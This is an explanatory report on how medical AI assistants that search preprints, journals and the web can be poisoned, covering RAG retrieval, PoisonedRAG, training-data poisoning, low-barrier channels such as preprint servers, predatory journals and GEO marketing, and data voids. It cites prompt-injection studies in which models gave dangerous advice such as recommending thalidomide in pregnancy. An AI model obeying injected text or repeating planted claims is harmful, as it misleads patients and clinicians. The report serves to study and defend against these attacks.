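# Poisoning Medical AI Assistants Through Preprints, Predatory Journals and Health Websites

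## What is a retrieval-based medical assistant, and what does it mean to poison one?

A medical assistant is any AI system that answers health questions. The term covers general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, and tools for clinicians. Many of these systems first search a collection of documents, called the corpus, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It gives the model access to material newer than its training and gives the reader sources to check, but it also lets anyone who can get a text into the corpus influence the answers. Retrieval poisoning is the placing of false or misleading documents where an assistant will retrieve them, in order to change its answers.

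More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's announcement *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (January 2026) reported a daily figure of more than 40 million, also from OpenAI. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of US adults said in early 2026 that they use AI for health information or advice. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, claims that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily, and the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats the company's figure. The ChatGPT counts are an upper limit on how many people a false web page could reach through that product, since ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web.

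### From question to answer

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.

The system usually starts by rewriting his question. In a cancer research example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT sends a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After processing the first results, it may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For the man with the sore knee, these might cover the interaction between the two drugs, the effect on the kidneys, and other painkillers. The answer can therefore draw on a page found through a query he never typed.

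Next comes the retriever, the component that scores documents against the query. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard design. Before any question arrives, developers split the documents into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever converts the query in the same way and measures the angle between the two vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

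similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the query and passage have little to do with each other. The score measures how closely their subjects match. A passage warning against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and a passage recommending the combination share most of their vocabulary, so both can score well.

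The system then gives the language model the question and the few best-scoring passages, and the model writes its answer from those passages. Finally, the assistant adds citations so that the man can open the pages behind each statement. OpenAI warns users that both search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

Even when nobody is attacking it, a retrieval-based assistant can base its answers on the wrong sources. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine each stage of the pipeline on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The retriever supplied 16 passages per question from a corpus that included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks, but only 22% of those passages were relevant. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, used irrelevant passages in their answers nearly twice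 as often as relevant ones. With retrieval switched on, GPT-4o's factual accuracy fell by up to 6%. Both models are now old, and the same team got better results by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the queries (up to 12% better for Llama on one test set).

The basic sequence doesn't test whether a passage is true. Developers can add such tests, or at least rank documents by quality as well as subject, and some evidently do. OpenAI says ChatGPT ranks results using "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, but it doesn't list those factors. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, describe how commercial research tools choose their sources as a "black box", which seems fair.

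### What an assistant can search

How exposed an assistant is depends first of all on its corpus.

The better-guarded sources are closed, curated libraries. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* states that the AI tool of that name draws exclusively on UpToDate, the company's reference work for clinicians. Another company page, *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum*, says that more than 7,600 clinicians write and edit over 13,000 topics. It also says that authors and specialty editors assess new studies, peer reviewers check the text, and another editor confirms how strongly the evidence supports each recommendation. An outsider cannot upload a page, and a false study could get in only if several reviewers failed to catch it.

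Scholarly indexes are much wider. The best known in medicine is PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature, and several assistants combine it with larger collections. Elicit, a research assistant, searches about 138 million papers from PubMed, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and updates its corpus weekly. The corpus includes preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. Searching more widely can find relevant papers that PubMed lacks. In a 2025 comparison cited by Elicit, OpenAlex contained 98.6% of 1,249 papers behind international clinical guidelines, against 93.0% for PubMed. When Elicit cannot access a paper's full text, it works from the title and abstract.

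Users may not realise how wide a range of sources these tools search. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude can connect to a similar tool named Consensus, describes this as a connection to "peer-reviewed scientific literature", but Singapore Management University's library service says the Consensus index includes preprints.

The third kind of corpus is the live web, which ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews both search. No editor approves a health page before it becomes searchable, and the entry conditions are mostly technical. For ChatGPT, a site has to let OpenAI's crawler in. For Google's AI features, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in search results with a snippet, and the site must not have opted out. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a page a place in any answer, and Google says its systems favour high-quality content and block spam.

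Some products, such as OpenEvidence, fall in between. OpenEvidence advertises content from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network journals. It uses RAG on sources it selects, so its corpus is narrower than a general index, but the company does not write the articles.

### Poisoning and its look-alikes

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of retrieval poisoning, which it called "knowledge corruption". The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts to the database so that the model will give that answer. Outside the laboratory, the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting such attacks, points out that a little false text on a website can be enough if the system retrieves it. In this report, a planted document is a text that someone publishes for this purpose. The attack doesn't change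 the language model, which still works as its makers intended but draws on false text.

People often confuse this with training-data poisoning, where the false text goes into the data from which a model learns. The main medical study of that attack is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, the team picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles about them, and replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training dataset, with these articles. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information. TechSpot does not give a clean model's error rate for comparison. The team also estimated, without carrying out the attack, that a similar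 attack on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate.

Two other results from the study are perhaps more worrying. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. Neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions repaired them. A separate filter did help, by comparing the model's output with a database of established medical relationships. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

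Poisoning retrieval is faster than poisoning training data. A false page aimed at training has to be online when a crawler collects data, and then the attacker has to wait for a developer to train and release a new model. A false paper aimed at retrieval only has to enter the index, which for a tool like Elicit can take about a week once its source databases have the paper. The damage is also easier to undo. Once someone notices the false document, the operator can remove it from the corpus so that later searches don't find it, though copies may survive elsewhere. A poisoned model, by contrast, keeps the falsehood in its parameters. The same document can also serve both attacks, because a page that a search tool retrieves today may later end up in training data.

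In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model receives, such as a web page or a message, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user or developer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated such attacks in 216 dialogues between patients and commercial models. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of those with the highest potential for harm, which included recommending thalidomide in pregnancy. A planted document can work without any commands by making a false claim in ordinary medical language, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and the OECD's summary lists poisoning and prompt injection as separate categories.

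Hallucination, which DeVerna and colleagues define as fluent, confident output that is factually incorrect or fabricated, can happen without an attacker. When Ong and colleagues had research tools write review articles in early 2025, expert readers of the best one found references to articles that did not exist, some of them credited to real researchers. A reader can catch that sort of error by looking up the reference. Looking up a planted document won't expose it, because it exists and does contain the claim, so an audit that checks whether references exist would miss it too. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated. That is a good result, but they tested whether the references existed and what kind of papers they were, not whether the papers supported OpenEvidence's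 claims.

Medical literature also contains honest errors, including mistaken findings and treatments that better evidence has since overturned, and TechSpot notes that even PubMed is not free of them. Poisoning differs in the author's intent, which a retriever cannot measure. An assistant that repeats an obsolete study fails in much the same way as one that repeats a planted study, so some defences apply to both.

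It can be impossible to tell afterwards which of these went wrong. DeVerna and colleagues recount the case of a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him or where the advice came from.

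### Where a false text can enter

An attacker will look for a low-barrier channel, where publishing costs little and checks on content are weak or absent. Three such channels matter most for medicine. Preprint servers post research papers without peer review, usually after some basic screening. Predatory journals charge authors a fee and give false or misleading accounts of their peer review and editorial practices. Health websites can be set up by anyone, who can then write the pages to rank well in search engines (search engine optimisation, or SEO) or to get AI systems to retrieve, cite or recommend them (generative engine optimisation, or GEO). SEO and GEO overlap heavily on Google since, according to the company, its AI features rely on its ordinary search ranking.

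Once published, a planted document must still score well enough to be among the few that reach the model. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. This is difficult to achieve on a well-studied question. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, the search can draw on decades of research and public health advice, and one dissenting page will probably be a small minority.

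A data void is a topic on which so little has been written that a few new documents dominate any search. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal extract that went on sale last month under a new brand name is safe for the liver, and the only pages about it are three that the seller put up. Whatever the retriever returns about the extract will come from the seller, and if it is false, there will be no correct answer to compete with it. Rare diseases and newly coined terms can also produce data voids, and a disease that researchers invent, as happened with "bixonimania", starts as a complete one. Query rewriting may worsen the problem, because a system that breaks a broad question into narrow ones is more likely to search for a subject that hardly anyone has covered.

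## How do unreliable papers reach the databases that assistants search?

A health website can fill a data void on Google, but it won't reach an assistant such as Elicit, which searches only scholarly papers. To influence such a tool, an attacker needs a document that looks like research and appears where a scholarly index will find it. The cheapest place is a preprint server, where posting is free.

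### What preprint servers check

Most medical preprint servers moderate submissions, although people often call preprints "unmoderated". Moderators, also called screeners, check whether a submission is research, comes with the right declarations and seems safe to post. Peer review is a separate check in which specialists judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions. medRxiv, SSRN, Research Square and Preprints.org all moderate medical papers, but none of them peer-reviews a paper before posting it.

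medRxiv describes the most thorough process. According to medRxiv (2022), in-house staff first check for ethics approval, a registration number if the study is a clinical trial, and details that could identify a patient, while software looks for plagiarism. The manuscript then goes to volunteer clinicians, who consider whether it reports health research with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public. If they have concerns, for example that a paper might discourage people from following important public health measures, senior staff discuss it. medRxiv doesn't take narrative reviews, opinion pieces or case reports. The whole process usually takes two to four days.

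Elsevier's server, SSRN, asks for much the same paperwork. Its *SSRN Medical or Health Science Preprint Checklist* calls for statements on funding, conflicts of interest, ethics approval and trial registration, and rules out studies that could cause harm. According to *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?*, the server's research integrity team also looks for falsified data, false claims of authorship and undisclosed AI use.

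Research Square is faster, taking 24 to 48 hours to post papers that authors submit directly, according to its help page *How long will it take for my preprint to be posted*. In that time, staff check the declarations, make sure no figures or tables are missing, and look for potential harm to people (see *What checks will my manuscript undergo before it is posted?*).

Preprints.org, which the publisher MDPI supports, takes about 24 hours to process a submission and accepts the widest range of papers. Its *Instructions for Authors* lists reviews, essays, hypotheses and case reports, so the site can accept a report on a single patient that medRxiv would refuse simply because of its type. The editors look for pseudoscience and may reject submissions with fake names or email addresses.

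Much of this screening consists of checking paperwork, which someone willing to invent a trial could also fake. The published procedures describe checking that an ethics statement is present, but don't mention contacting the ethics committee. The harm check depends on a screener noticing the danger. A clinician would probably block a paper that told people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, but a false claim that an obscure supplement is safe for the liver looks harmless unless the reader already knows the claim is false.

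Sites where users upload files themselves have weaker checks. Zenodo, a repository that CERN runs for research of any kind, uses software and human moderators to remove spam, but its page *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* states that the moderators "are not domain experts" and can't evaluate scientific quality. Zenodo also limits the visibility of uploads from users it hasn't yet cleared, for instance by keeping search engines from indexing them.

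ResearchGate, a social network for academics, comes closest to being unmoderated. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tested it with one fake paper. Through Google Scholar alerts, they had noticed a series of thin, near-identical papers on AI and hacking, many dated February 2025, that repeatedly cited the same few people. They had ChatGPT write a paper on digital forensics with no data, vague conclusions and citations to at least three of the suspicious papers, then uploaded it under invented names. They added disclaimers on the title page and at the end saying that AI had generated the text as an experiment.

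The two researchers got round ResearchGate's requirement that one author match a verified profile, and the site never asked for institutional credentials. The fake paper received a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference number for scholarly articles. Within 24 hours, the citation counts of the suspicious papers had gone up. ResearchGate still hadn't removed the fake when the researchers wrote up their results.

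This was one non-medical paper on one site, and the pair concede that something else could have changed the citation counts. They counted only the citations that the fake paper gave to other papers, and they didn't test whether an AI assistant would find it. Still, a moderator would have known from the title page alone that the paper was fake.

Preprints face weak entry checks, but *Can I trust this paper?* (Anikin, 2025), a review of how to spot unreliable research, finds no indication that they report their studies noticeably worse than journal articles do, though Anikin calls the evidence very limited. He adds that servers can withdraw a bad preprint much faster than journals can withdraw an article. However, Preprints.org warns authors that it can't completely remove a paper once it is online, because the DOI record is permanent and other databases may already have copied the details.

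### Predatory journals, paper mills and hijacked journals

A preprint normally carries a notice that nobody has peer-reviewed it. A predatory journal sells the opposite notice.

In 2019, an international group of researchers agreed to define predatory journals as those that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" (quoted in Rice, Skidmore and Cobey, 2021, *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews*). The definition lists four signs: false or misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency, and aggressive, indiscriminate solicitation of authors.

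The definition joins those signs with "and/or", so it doesn't specify how many a journal must show. Rice and colleagues suggest two, after first clearing any journal that appears in the Directory of Open Access Journals or belongs to the Committee on Publication Ethics. In *A descriptive study found low prevalence of presumed predatory publications*, Boulos, Rothfus and colleagues (2022) graded papers on a scale from "reputable" to "presumed predatory" instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, because they regard the status as "fluid and subjective".

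Articles in journals labeled predatory also vary in quality. Rice and colleagues discuss a sample of 1,907 biomedical studies from presumed predatory journals. Fewer than half reported ethics approval, and their overall quality was far below that of studies in other journals. But some were about as good as ordinary published research, and 13 of the trials (14%) were publicly registered.

*Predatory journals*, a 2025 joint editorial by Laine, Babski and other members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, cites an estimate that there were more than 15,000 predatory journals in 2021. These journals advertise fast publication. Cobey and Moher's *Predatory Journals Threaten the Integrity of Science* opens with a sample invitation that promises publication within four days.

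Prices are harder to determine because the journals tend to hide them. Laine and colleagues complain of unclear charges for submitting, processing and even withdrawing a paper. In the worst cases, the journal takes the fee and never publishes the article. Jamaluddin, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, report that many journals charge substantial fees, while others offer lower prices or flexible payment, which may appeal to authors with little money.

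Readers could once spot many predatory journals by their bad English and crude websites. Jamaluddin and colleagues warn that this no longer works, because generative AI can quickly produce a polished site, invented editorial content and convincing policy documents.

A hijacked journal impersonates a real one by using its title and its ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical. A reader who looks up the title finds the real journal's record and may not realise that the article came from somewhere else. Software that recognises journals by title or ISSN could also attribute the article to the real journal.

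Paper mills are businesses that write manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Many of these papers end up in genuine journals. Adam Day, who runs the publishing analytics company Clear Skies, told Chemistry World that around one in 50 papers show signs of coming from a paper mill. Clear Skies has a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem is large, since the publisher Hindawi retracted over 8,000 paper-mill articles in 2023. Removing every predatory journal from a corpus would not remove the paper-mill articles in genuine journals.

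The typical customer of a paper mill or predatory journal wants a publication for their CV, so most of this material wasn't planted to mislead AI tools. But an attacker could buy the same services.

### What the indexes admit

An assistant can find a published paper only if an index it searches holds a copy or a record of it. Indexes differ a lot in which papers they include.

The US National Library of Medicine admits a journal to MEDLINE only after a formal scientific review. Most people search MEDLINE through PubMed, which also includes papers from outside MEDLINE. Jamaluddin and colleagues point out that doctors who confuse the two can overestimate the quality of what they find.

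Some of the additional papers come from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. The archive vets journals that want to deposit their articles, but it also accepts individual manuscripts from researchers whose funders require them to make their work free to read. These manuscripts can come from journals that would have failed the vetting. An outsider with no research grant can't easily add papers this way, so PubMed is probably harder to poison than one would expect from its size.

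Vetting a journal can also fail. Laine and colleagues acknowledge that indexes may include some predatory journals that have "fallen through the cracks". Other journals start out respectable and decline after admission, sometimes under a new owner. *Lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic and recent developments* (Lawson, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a write-up of lectures by the research-integrity specialist David Moher, cites an analysis that found 367 COVID-19 articles in predatory journals between January and May 2020. Some of those journals were in PubMed and MEDLINE.

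Google Scholar's software crawls the web for documents that look like scholarly papers, with no panel choosing which journals to include, which is how it recommended the suspicious hacking papers to Al-Sinani and Mitchell. But Watson and Zhang's *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* summarises a study of predatory dermatology journals in which only 1,146 of 4,164 articles, about 28%, appeared in Google Scholar.

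Crossref is a membership organisation that registers DOIs for publishers and preprint servers, together with basic details such as each paper's title and authors. It doesn't assess the paper's quality. Other databases build on its records, including OpenAlex, which Elicit searches. A weak paper with a DOI can therefore end up in an assistant's corpus without anyone having assessed its content.

Predatory journals are included in fewer indexes than ordinary journals, and Rice and colleagues describe articles in predatory journals as often hard to find through database searches. This should protect an assistant that relies on MEDLINE much better than one that searches OpenAlex or the open web.

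### How a weak paper gains standing

A claim from a predatory journal can reach an assistant that excludes that journal if a review in a respectable journal repeats and cites the claim. A user who checks the assistant's citation will then see a reputable source. Some people call this citation laundering, although the authors who do it usually don't know that anything is wrong. An article in the journal *Cureus* cited the bixonimania preprints in this way, and *Cureus* later retracted the article.

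In a 2025 study, Watson and Zhang measured how often papers indexed in Web of Science, a selective citation database, cite articles from predatory journals. They examined 25 medical journals from a publisher that the US Federal Trade Commission recognises as predatory. Web of Science indexes none of these journals, but by July 2023, papers it does index had cited 1,151 of their 3,671 articles, or 31.4%. The 3,613 citing papers included 137 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, and seven practice guidelines. The yearly number of citing papers rose from 64 in 2014 to 665 in 2022.

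The leak clearly exists, but citation counts are a poor measure of the damage. Half of the cited articles had only one citation. Some citations will have been critical or made in passing, and Watson and Zhang didn't examine how the citing papers used the articles. In an earlier study they describe, 65.4% of 78 reviews that cited predatory journals used the articles substantively. Watson and Zhang also had no comparison group of ordinary journals, so it is hard to say whether 31.4% is high. Earlier work on Turkish and social science predatory journals found rates of 6–13%.

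A better-known figure probably describes only one Cochrane review. Lawson and colleagues state that 8.5% of the articles included in Cochrane reviews, which many doctors treat as the gold standard among systematic reviews, came from predatory journals. They cite a three-page comment by J. A. Hayden, *Predatory publishing dilutes and distorts evidence in systematic reviews* (2020). The number probably comes from a study that Hayden's team published in full a year later, *Meta-epidemiological study of publication integrity, and quality of conduct and reporting* (Hayden, Ellis and colleagues, 2021). That study examined 279 trials, all from a single Cochrane review on exercise for chronic low back pain, and classed 9% as coming from presumed predatory publishers.

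Boulos and colleagues checked a much broader sample of 6,965 citations from 321 Cochrane reviews and flagged 75 (about 1%) as concerning. The reviews came from only two of Cochrane's networks, so 1% isn't a figure for all of Cochrane either, but it is a far better guide than 8.5%.

The weak trials don't seem to have changed the reviews' conclusions much. Hayden and colleagues found that the predatory trials were worse in almost every respect they checked, but did not appear to have inflated effects. Rice and Skidmore found that four of the 71 trials in a review of psychological and social therapies for people on opioid treatment came from journals that looked predatory, and that leaving them out did not change the results.

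That is only mildly reassuring about poisoning. These trials were presumably honest but badly done, so their errors had no reason to favor a particular result, whereas someone who writes a planted trial chooses its result. A systematic review also compares each trial with all the others, while an assistant may give its model only a handful of passages, so one false paper can make up a much larger share of the evidence.

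A single unreliable preprint can distort meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. In November 2020, before AI assistants became common, a team led by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt posted a preprint on Research Square reporting that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, cut deaths from COVID-19 by about 90%. Other researchers included the trial in meta-analyses, and its large effect shifted the combined results in ivermectin's favour. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, then found copied passages in the paper and data that contradicted its account of the trial. Research Square withdrew the preprint in July 2021. When the team behind one of the meta-analyses re-examined the evidence, they found that the apparent survival benefit depended largely on trials with a high risk of bias or possible fraud.

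The preprint was online for eight months and spread because people found it, believed it and cited it. A tool that updates its corpus weekly could start using a paper like that within days.

All the studies above count citations by human authors, so they don't show how often assistants cite predatory journals. Lotan and colleagues audited OpenEvidence's references but did not check them for predatory journals. An auditor doing so would have to classify every cited journal as predatory or not, and two auditors using different checklists could get different totals from the same answers.

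### What servers and editors are doing about it

AI has made the screeners' job harder. Volunteer moderators used to judge a submission partly by how well it engaged with the existing literature, but Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, told *Nature* that they can no longer do this (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026). *AI slop* (2025), from the engineering server engrXiv, describes burnt-out volunteers and submissions from "independent researchers" who may not be real people.

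Screening out every paper that AI helped to write isn't realistic either. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89% of the open-access biomedical papers in PubMed Central from December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Their method can't distinguish papers in which AI corrected the grammar from those in which it wrote the discussion section.

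arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, has the toughest new rules. Since October 2025, it has asked for proof that a journal or conference has already accepted computer science reviews and position papers after peer review (Singh, 2025). Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). More recently, arXiv capped the number of papers that one person can submit. That decision prompted *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026), which discusses what other platforms might do.

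The medical servers have been more cautious. openRxiv, the organisation behind medRxiv and its sister server bioRxiv, says in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that it has yet to see the kind of deluge that other archives report. It requires every author to be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that it can contact about suspected fraud. Staff may further review and decline a paper that has many fabricated references or a discussion written entirely by AI. openRxiv also reserves the right to limit how much an author can submit.

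Preprints.org responded in April 2026 to *Nature*'s coverage of the invented disease. Its editorial office wrote in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that since 2024 it had introduced closer checks on authors, rules on disclosing AI use and a larger role for its advisory board. It also placed some of the responsibility on AI developers, whose systems appear to treat early research as if it were as well tested as peer-reviewed work. Preprints.org has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is reasonable because its screeners were never meant to certify medical advice.

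Most of these measures are meant to limit the number of submissions. A cap helps against someone who posts 50 papers a month to inflate their citation counts, but it does little against an attacker who needs only one paper on a subject nobody else has covered. Identity checks should help more, because they make it harder to publish under an invented name and give the server someone to hold responsible. However, they wouldn't stop a researcher from using their real name and affiliation to promote a product they sell.

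Journal editors have fewer tools, since they can't control what predatory journals print. In their joint editorial, Laine and colleagues urge authors to check a journal before submitting to it, and ask universities to review where their staff publish. They want editors to warn authors who cite a journal of doubtful legitimacy, which is probably the most useful step against citation laundering. They also recommend sending cease-and-desist letters to predatory publishers, but admit that many are "ghost entities" whose owners are hard to identify. The most obvious remedy is a complete and current list of predatory journals, but the editors say that none exists and that making one isn't feasible because new journals keep appearing and old ones vanish.

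## How does commercial health content end up in assistants' answers?

An assistant that searches the web may cite a health page that is an advertisement alongside a university's page. Unlike a preprint or journal article, a health page doesn't have to look like research. Clinics and supplement sellers have spent years learning how to get their pages in front of patients, and much of that work now also helps those pages appear in AI answers, whether or not the sellers had AI in mind.

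### From search ranking to AI citation

In ordinary search, businesses use SEO to rank high in a list of links. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么* (宋 and 王, 2026), a Chinese explainer on generative engine optimization, gives the Putian hospitals, a network of private hospitals in China, as a classic example. The patient still has to pick a link from the list and read the page.

An assistant chooses sources for the user. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether stem cells could help her autistic son. The chatbot might run separate searches for clinical trials, side effects and prices. Universities don't publish price lists, so a clinic that would never reach the first page of results for her original question could rank first in the price search. If the chatbot uses a passage from the clinic's page, she reads the clinic's claim as part of the answer, and the clinic's name may appear only in a small link beside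 it.

The pages that AI answers cite differ a lot from those at the top of an ordinary search. SE Ranking, which sells SEO software, compared the two for German health searches on Google (Deda, 2026, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*). It found that, on average, only 36% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were among the top 10 ordinary results for the same search. Another 18% were in the next 10, and about a quarter weren't in the top 100.

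Google says its AI features rely on its ordinary ranking, which seems hard to reconcile with these numbers. Query fan-out probably explains the discrepancy, since a page can rank well for a query Google's model wrote but badly for the one the user typed. Deda didn't test this explanation.

GEO is the business of getting brands into those answers. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), quotes Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for an industry association. He says that SEO firms compete for a position in the search results, while GEO firms compete over how often a brand appears in AI answers. GEO firms measure success by asking the assistants a set of questions before and after the work. If the brand was missing before and now appears with the description the client wanted, the firm has basically done its job.

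Search engine optimisation (SEO) and generative engine optimisation (GEO) overlap, since a clear, well-organised page on a clinic's own site can help with both. GEO differs most from SEO when a firm spreads articles about its client across other websites and social media accounts. These articles can work without any human readers, as long as an assistant retrieves them, whereas an SEO page is useful only if it attracts human visitors.

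### Promotion, exaggeration and fabrication

Most GEO is probably legal. Two competition-law scholars at Nankai University in China, 陈 and 朱 (2026), try to separate optimisation from poisoning in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*. They argue that a company that publishes true, checkable information to get an assistant to pick it up is competing normally, even if it repeats the information many times. Inventing rankings, ratings or expert reviews is false advertising. In the difficult cases, no single statement is plainly false, but a company selects and repeats the favourable ones until an AI system produces a one-sided conclusion.

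A clinic promotes itself when it lists its services and its doctors' real qualifications. It exaggerates when it describes the one small trial in which patients improved and leaves out the others, and it fabricates when it makes up a trial. Retrieval poisoning covers misleading documents as well as false ones, so the exaggerated page would count if the clinic wrote it to change assistants' answers, but not if the clinic wrote it to attract patients through Google. Someone who asked an assistant would read the same text in either case.

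Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments make many exaggerated claims. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* describes an October 2025 search that found six such businesses, where earlier work had reported one. Each advertised between six and ten unproven interventions. They claimed to treat conditions including spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis, autism and cerebral palsy. The researchers also recorded the businesses' research claims and patient testimonials.

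Research institutes rarely spend much on online marketing, so the clinics' version of the science can be easier to find than the scientists' own. The problem is older than AI search. According to *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, Google had for years treated for-profit clinics as the experts on unproven therapies.

Labelling a text as an advertisement may not be enough to fix this. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models chose a given drug in 35% of responses without an ad and in 47.6% with a clearly labelled ad for it. That is a large effect for a labelled ad, and a clinic's web page usually carries no such label.

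### Which sources chatbots cite on stem cells

The best evidence on how often sellers' pages reach health answers comes from a study in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, led by health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) gives the main results.

The team asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells and three conditions (Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy), such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran the queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto to see whether location mattered. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links to sources, about nine per query.

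For-profit businesses selling treatments received 23.4% of those chatbot links, about six times the share that went to government and other public bodies (3.7%). Research institutions received 49.1%, news media 11.9% and community organisations 9.7%.

Individual products differed widely from the average. For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Google's Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six had the same web to draw on, so the clinics' marketing can't explain the gap by itself. The rest presumably comes from which search service each chatbot uses and how it ranks or filters the results. If so, developers can keep most sellers out. A low share doesn't prove that a chatbot's answers were good, since it could have cited other kinds of weak sources.

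About 17.3% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, went to clinics that don't sell stem cell treatments. These clinics offer applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy for autistic people. The researchers hadn't asked about ABA, and they believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

That is plausible, because parents who search for stem cells and autism are the customers an ABA clinic wants. But a clinic might also write about stem cells to warn parents against them, and a count of links doesn't show which reason applies. Either way, writing about a treatment outside their business was enough to get these clinics cited as sources on it.

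The study counted sources, so it doesn't show how many answers were wrong because of a clinic's page. A chatbot might cite a clinic for the price of an injection and a university for whether it works. An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* assessed the answers themselves. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, five popular chatbots gave problematic answers to half of a set of medical questions, including some about stem cells. A bad answer could just as well come from the model's own mistake as from a seller's page.

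### Google's health summaries

In January 2026, the *Guardian* published an investigation of Google's AI Overviews in which medical charities and experts reviewed health summaries. As Deda recounts, one summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this advice wrong and potentially harmful because it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another summary gave misleading information about liver blood tests that could make people with serious liver disease think they were healthy. Google replied that the newspaper had taken many of the examples out of context, and that the vast majority of AI Overviews are correct and cite trustworthy sites. The *Guardian* reported that Google later removed the summaries for some searches about liver test results.

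Neither example involved a product for sale, and both may be bad summaries of good pages. SE Ranking's analysis, published later that month, examined the sources instead. In December 2025, the company ran 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin and collected 465,823 citations from the AI Overviews.

YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.43% of all citations. NDR, a public broadcaster, was second with 3.04%, and the MSD Manuals, a long-established medical reference, were third with 2.08%. Academic research and medical journals accounted for 0.48%, and German and foreign government bodies together accounted for 0.74%. SE Ranking classed 34.45% of the citations as coming from "more reliable" sources and the other 65.55% as coming from less reliable ones.

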